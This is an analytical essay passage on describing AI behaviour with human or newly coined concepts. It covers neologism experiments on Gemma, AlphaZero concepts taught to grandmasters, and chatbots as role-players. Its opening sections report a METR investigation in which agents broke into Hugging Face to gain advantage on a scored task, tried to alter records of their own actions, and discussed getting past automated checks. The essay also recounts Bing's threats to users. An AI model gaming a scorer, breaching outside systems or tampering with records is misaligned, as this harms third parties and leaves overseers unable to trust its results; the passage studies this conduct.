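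The investigators found excerpts hard to interpret without a lot of context. A more complete set of transcripts helped because it let them trace messages to the agents that wrote them. One LessWrong commenter had the impression that traces were becoming less legible but were still reasonably readable. In September 2026, OpenAI said the traces of its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, are harder to monitor.

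### What motive words add and what they invent

As Dennett argued, motive words are worth using when they help us predict what an agent will do. For example, agents that considered themselves poisoned were often very interested in altering the records of what they had already done. Someone who knew that the agents were trying to deceive the scorer could have predicted this, but a list of their commands alone gives no reason to expect it.

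Words for human motives can lead to wrong predictions about agents. We would expect a person who covers his tracks to hide incriminating thoughts as well as actions. METR found no evidence that the agents tried to disguise their reasoning, although a scorer with access to the full transcript would have seen it. METR isn't sure why. Agents often wrote about getting past automated checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to deceive people. Simply calling the agents "deceptive" doesn't distinguish getting past automated checks from deceiving people.

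The agents' ethical language was an equally uneven guide to their behavior. One agent considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and requested the other agents' consent. An agent called 38148C vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent dropped the idea. Yet 38148C had found Hugging Face credentials for the group and played a leading part in the attack. We would expect a person who objects to an improper email to object to a break-in too, so attributing scruples to 38148C correctly predicts its veto but not its part in the attack.

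People can also infer a motive to explain an agent's behavior when the record is incomplete. METR writes that one coordinating agent seemed to lose interest in the attack after a search didn't turn up what it needed. But the agent's transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may instead have run out of budget.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others, and a few agents called this altruistic. Many thought they were already disqualified, so they had little to lose. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. "Altruism", "obedience" and "nothing to lose" all fit much of what these agents did, but only altruism would lead us to expect the same help from an agent that still has a good chance of passing and receives no request.

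### Tests that would separate the readings

After an agent acts, we can easily find a motive that fits what it did, just as we could find emotion words that fit the results of steering. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers an agent that notes that an action may be unauthorised and then continues. We can say that the agent cared more about success than about the limit, but if it had stopped, we could have said that it respected the limit.

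Researchers could test the rival explanations of the Hugging Face attack by recreating it in a sealed simulation, with a harmless stand-in for the outside company. In some runs, the stand-in would appear to hold only information about the scorer, in others only solutions, and in others nothing relevant. If agents attack mainly to understand the scorer, they should attack most often when they expect to find information about it. If they attack to get solutions, that should happen most often when they expect to find solutions. If they follow the group, they should attack whenever the others do, even when they expect to find nothing useful. The researchers would need to write down these predictions before running the simulation, and to test many agents because different agents may have different motives.

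Researchers could also change the traces, as Macar and colleagues did with a model's remarks about its own survival. If they replaced an agent's remarks about the scorer before it decided whether to join, they would learn whether those remarks affect the decision. They still wouldn't know whether the scorer matters in some way that doesn't appear in the text.

The forum post proposes looking inside the model for a representation of what the agent is allowed to do. Researchers would check whether the strength of this representation predicts when agents stop, including with new wording and new tasks, and whether changing the representation makes them more or less likely to stop. The author had trained a small network to add three-digit numbers and could read the carries from its activations almost perfectly, but some convincing explanations of how the network used its activations failed on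 new examples.

Researchers cannot currently run any of these tests on the model that carried out most of the attack. METR quotes OpenAI as saying it has deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted research access to it. Researchers could test GPT-5.6 Sol instead, but it powered only about one in twenty of the agents, and it may not respond to the same changes.

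## Attempts to describe models with new concepts

METR's investigators had to learn what the agents in the Hugging Face attack meant by "poisoned" before they could predict what a poisoned agent would do. Some researchers deliberately look for concepts that a machine uses and people lack, and try to teach them to people. Chalmers's generalised attitudes and Cappelen and Dever's alien contents allow for such concepts but don't identify any. If learning one helps people predict the machine better, their old vocabulary was missing something, and they can at least partly fill the gap.

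### The argument for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines divide up the world differently. They see interpreting a machine as partly a communication problem that calls for new words (neologisms), some to teach human concepts to machines and others to teach machine concepts to people. Their example of a machine concept comes from 2016, when the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. They suspect that a general concept lay behind the move and that nobody has grasped it yet.

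A new word would also remind researchers not to assume too much. In 2017, OpenAI found a single number inside a network that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a label such as "sentiment_M", with M for machine, because the neuron probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways that nobody has worked out. Ibrahim and Cheng apply much the same caution to methods, with examples of training and testing models without human-centred assumptions.

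Hewitt and colleagues assume, but do not show, that people and machines have different concepts. Their conclusion is also more modest than their title. They grant that it may be possible to describe any unfamiliar concept in ordinary words, but argue that the description could be long and cumbersome. Someone without the word "house" would have to explain what she meant every time, and could hardly form "houseboat". So by their own account, we may be able to understand what machines do even if we lack convenient words for it.

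### Adding a word to a frozen model

To teach a model a new word, Hewitt and colleagues add a token to its vocabulary. They put the new word into prompts and adjust only its embedding, the list of numbers that stands for it in the input, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent. Training looks for the embedding E that solves

minimise over E: average of L(x, y_c, y_r)

Here x is a prompt that contains the new word, y_c is a response with the desired property and y_r is a response without it. The loss L falls as the model becomes more likely to produce y_c relative to y_r.

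In the first experiment, the new word replaced "ensure" in instructions such as "ensure that the response is at least 600 words". Gemma, a small open model from Google, never met the length requirements in the test when the prompt used "ensure", but met them much more often with the new word. The network's weights hadn't changed, so it must have been able to write long responses all along. Concluding from its failures that it lacked this ability would have been the mistake that Millière and Rathkopf call auxiliary oversight.

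The second word was for diversity. The researchers tested it by having Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within ten tries 69% of the time. Gemma guesses 5 and 7 far more often than other numbers, so even after 100 tries it would have found the number only about 20% of the time. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied and greatly raised its chances of finding the number.

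Length and variety are human concepts, so these experiments are evidence that new words help people control a model, not that they help people understand one. A third experiment started from the model's judgments instead. Gemma scored its own responses, and the researchers trained a word, "good_M", on the contrast between those it scored highest and lowest. Gemma's average score was 3.8 out of 5 when they asked for an "extremely good_M" response and 3.2 when they asked for an "extremely not good_M" one. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good_M, Gemma refused, and refusals were often among the responses it scored lowest.

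People learn from this that Gemma gives its own refusals low scores, which can be said in ordinary words. The main text also doesn't compare "good_M" with "good", so readers can't tell whether the new word captures anything the old one misses.

### Asking the model what the word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) went on to train seven new words for a newer Gemma model and ask it what they meant. The words stood for properties such as brevity, flattery and wrong answers. On average, a new word closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual responses and the training examples.

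The training examples contained no definitions, but Gemma could often describe the words. It defined the word for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". Since a model's self-explanation may sound plausible without being accurate, the researchers put each description into the prompt in place of the word and measured whether it had the same effect, a method they call plug-in evaluation. For the main test, Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and a Gemini model condensed the replies into an instruction. These instructions closed 83% of the gap on average.

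One weakness of the test is that different things can produce the same result, as with the two adding programs. The instruction for wrong answers was to reply with something like a random word or string of characters, and it made Gemma's responses even more wrong than the training examples. But random characters and a believable falsehood both count as wrong, so a high score doesn't establish that the instruction captures what the word means to Gemma.

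The researchers also asked Gemma for synonyms. It suggested "lack" as one synonym for a new word that they had trained to produce single-sentence answers. When they asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median response from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained on the new word, fell from 37 sentences to 4. When asked for a lack answer about tiramisu, Gemma listed three ingredients and added "Repeat." Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they affect models in a way that people wouldn't expect.

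The table lists some of the other synonyms, each followed by the percentage of the gap it closed when the researchers used it in place of the new word. The second column shows the ordinary word whose embedding they started training from.

| Trained to produce | Starting word | Synonyms from Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Short text | accurate | exact (36), precise (48), accurate (27), identical (57) |
| A single sentence | accurate | statement (86), declaration (51), record (0), text (60) |
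| Frequent use of "like" | single | solitary (2), lone (1), isolated (1), single (5) |
| Flattery | single | unmatched (17), unrivaled (25), uncommon (10), unique (17) |

"Exact" and "precise" are synonyms of "accurate", and "solitary" and "lone" are synonyms of "single", so these lists may reflect where training began rather than what the new word came to mean. "Accurate" was meant as a neutral starting point, but it shortened responses by itself. The list for single sentences doesn't have this problem. "Record" had no effect there, so the phrase "give me a … answer" can't be what shortens responses.

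People may see a link between "lack" and brevity. A person asked for a "lack" answer might guess that something should be missing and keep it short. The researchers judged the two unrelated from their own sense of what the words mean, and the main text reports no test with other people. The word also worked on Gemini, but Google made both models, and they may have learned from similar text.

Most of these words stand for things that already have English names. The exception is a word for responses that are more probable under a Gemini model than a reference answer is. A person couldn't reliably recognise such a response by reading it. When the researchers used the new word, 66.7% of Gemma's responses had this property, compared with 28.1% when they gave Gemma five examples instead.

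Much of what the new word for probability conveys may be brevity. When the researchers used their new word for "short", 72.2% of the responses had the property, more than with the word for probability. But when they asked for responses with more numbers, 10.2% had the property, and adding the word for probability raised this to 24.4%, although hardly any of those responses were short. So Gemma learned something beyond "short", which the researchers didn't try to teach people.

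### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became far better at chess than any human by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could accurately read many human chess concepts from its network, even though the program never saw a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have and tried to teach them to human players.

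Before AlphaZero moves, it searches a tree of possible moves and replies. The researchers compared the line of play it preferred with worse lines from the same search. They recorded the network's activations at each step and looked for a list of numbers, v, that would score the preferred line higher than the worse ones throughout. A position's score is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching number in v. The researchers also kept the total size of the numbers in v as small as possible, which made most of them zero.

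Suppose a position in the preferred line has the activations (2, 5) and the matching position in a worse line has (2, 3). The list (0, 1) gives them scores of 5 and 3. The list (1, 1) also separates them, with scores of 7 and 5, but the method picks (0, 1) because its numbers have a smaller sum. Some plans work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, and for these the preferred line has to score lower.

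Schut and colleagues treat each such list as a candidate concept. They focused on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since simpler ideas would have been settled earlier in training. They then applied two filters to the candidates.

The first test was whether another program could learn the concept. The researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student, one that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions for that concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. The concept passed only if the student learned more from these positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

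The second filter was for novelty. The researchers fed AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and checked which set of activations could better reconstruct each concept. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always did better, which removed another 27.1%. Novel here means less present in grandmasters' games as AlphaZero's network represents them, so a grandmaster might know the concept but avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent.

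### Teaching the grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions of some kind, each worked on three or four concepts, with no overlap between players. They tried four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried four new puzzles per concept. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

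| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and together they went from 13 correct answers to 24. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept.

The statistics are less reliable than they appear. The published gain for the fourth player is six percentage points, which fits 7 of 16 but not 7 of 15. Schut and colleagues also report a standard error of 0.12 for the average gain, but because players can only gain or lose whole puzzles, the published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain may still be larger than chance would explain, but by much less than the paper suggests. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

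The main doubt is about what the players learned, and a larger sample wouldn't remove it. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might start to look for quieter and stranger moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but think that experienced players look for unobvious moves anyway. They compared teaching a concept with teaching random positions when they tested the student program, but not when they tested the grandmasters. If players who studied AlphaZero's solutions for one concept improved just as much on puzzles for another, they would have learned AlphaZero's general style.

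In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the same square. The pawn's new position weakened the king's defences, so in one continuation AlphaZero could give up its queen and reach a better position. The player who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

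Provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens are old ideas in chess, and the researchers could explain this plan in ordinary chess language, but the grandmaster was surprised to see the ideas combined. The researchers found it much harder to say what the puzzles for a concept had in common. Their description of this concept mentions exploiting weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, which would fit many plans. So even if the players did learn the concept, they may just have gained a better sense of when familiar ideas apply. Schut and colleagues suggest something similar, since AlphaZero puts less weight on the value of its pieces than people do.

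This is still the best evidence that people can learn something new from a machine's internals. But it comes from a game with clear rules and a program that supplies the right answers. Most of what a language model does can't be checked against a comparable source.

### Chatbots as role-players

Another way to avoid being misled by words like "wants" and "believes" is to change what they describe. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, propose that a chatbot plays a character. Its developers begin each conversation with hidden text that describes, say, a friendly and knowledgeable assistant, and the model continues the text as that character plausibly would. We can then say that the character wants or believes something without saying that the network does.

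The character can change as the conversation goes on. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and told others that it loved them. Novels and films are full of rejected lovers and rogue computers, so a conversation that resembles such a story can lead the model to play that character. On this account, the threats don't show what the model is really like, because there is no true self behind the characters.

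"Role-play" is a human concept too, and Shanahan and colleagues point out where it fails. They argue that a language model, unlike an actor who studies one part in advance, maintains a range of characters that fit the text so far, and each new word narrows that range. They illustrate this with a game of 20 questions in which a chatbot is supposed to have thought of an object. If we ask it to reveal the object, its reply will fit its earlier answers. If we regenerate the reply, we sometimes get a different object that fits equally well, whereas a person who had thought of an object couldn't honestly change it.

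This prediction is a good one, and the description "it is thinking of an object" leads to the wrong one. The prediction applies only if the model hasn't written the object down. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could record its choice in a hidden monologue, as a reasoning model can in its trace.

Role-play explains much less about the process that produces a model's answers. Shanahan and colleagues deliberately take no position on whether a network represents its characters internally, and they are mainly concerned with models before reinforcement learning. When Claude added 36 and 59, it claimed to have carried the 1. Role-play accounts for that explanation, because a character who went to school would say the same, but it gives us no reason to expect the two parallel paths that produced the sum. Sofroniew and colleagues' steering experiments provide some of the missing detail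 about the process. They found a pattern for "desperate" that changed what the assistant did.

Some predictions can also be made without the idea of a character. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that says France are the World Cup champions because its training ended before Argentina won in 2022. They explain this as the chatbot playing a well-informed person from an earlier time. We can predict the same mistake just from knowing that its training text ended before the final.

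Role-play can explain nearly any behaviour after the fact, since a chatbot that lies can be described as playing a liar and one that tells the truth as playing an honest assistant. As with emotion words, researchers need to use the description to predict behaviour before they observe it. Calling a harmful action role-play also doesn't make it less serious. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between taking an action and role-playing it starts to look unimportant once a chatbot can send emails.

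### Whether new words domesticate too

People usually explain new words with old ones. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that any description of a concept in ordinary language will inevitably resemble concepts we already have. Readers of "sentiment_M" may soon forget the M. "Grokking" was a new technical term, but it still suggested sudden insight. So a new word can make a model's computation seem misleadingly familiar, just as an old one can, and readers may be less likely to notice because the new word sounds technical.

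One reply is that using a new word can correct a poor first explanation of it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim judge a new word by whether people can communicate something useful with it, for example by asking for responses that are "good_M" but short. They acknowledge that this doesn't solve the problem of faithfulness. "Lack" is useful for getting short answers from Gemma even though nobody knows why it works.

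People can also learn a concept from examples, as the grandmasters did, and then they depend less on how it is worded. But human categories can still affect what they learn. A player who studies four solutions has to decide what they have in common, and may settle on a familiar concept that fits all four but is wrong. The player can only discover the mistake from further cases.

Prediction is a stricter test of a term than use, and a term can pass it whether it is explained in new or existing vocabulary. Wen and colleagues explained "carry potential" entirely in existing vocabulary, yet the term predicts where Qwen makes mistakes better than "it carries" does. Their explanation preserved the difference between the model and a schoolchild, so at least in this respect it did not make the process seem more familiar than it is.

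The grandmasters also had to make predictions, but only about which move AlphaZero would choose in positions they hadn't seen. Researchers could test whether a new concept reveals more than the old vocabulary by teaching it to one group and giving another group the best description they can write in ordinary words. Both groups would then predict what the model does with new inputs and after changes to its activations. If the first group did no better, the new word would be only a convenient abbreviation. None of these studies made that comparison.
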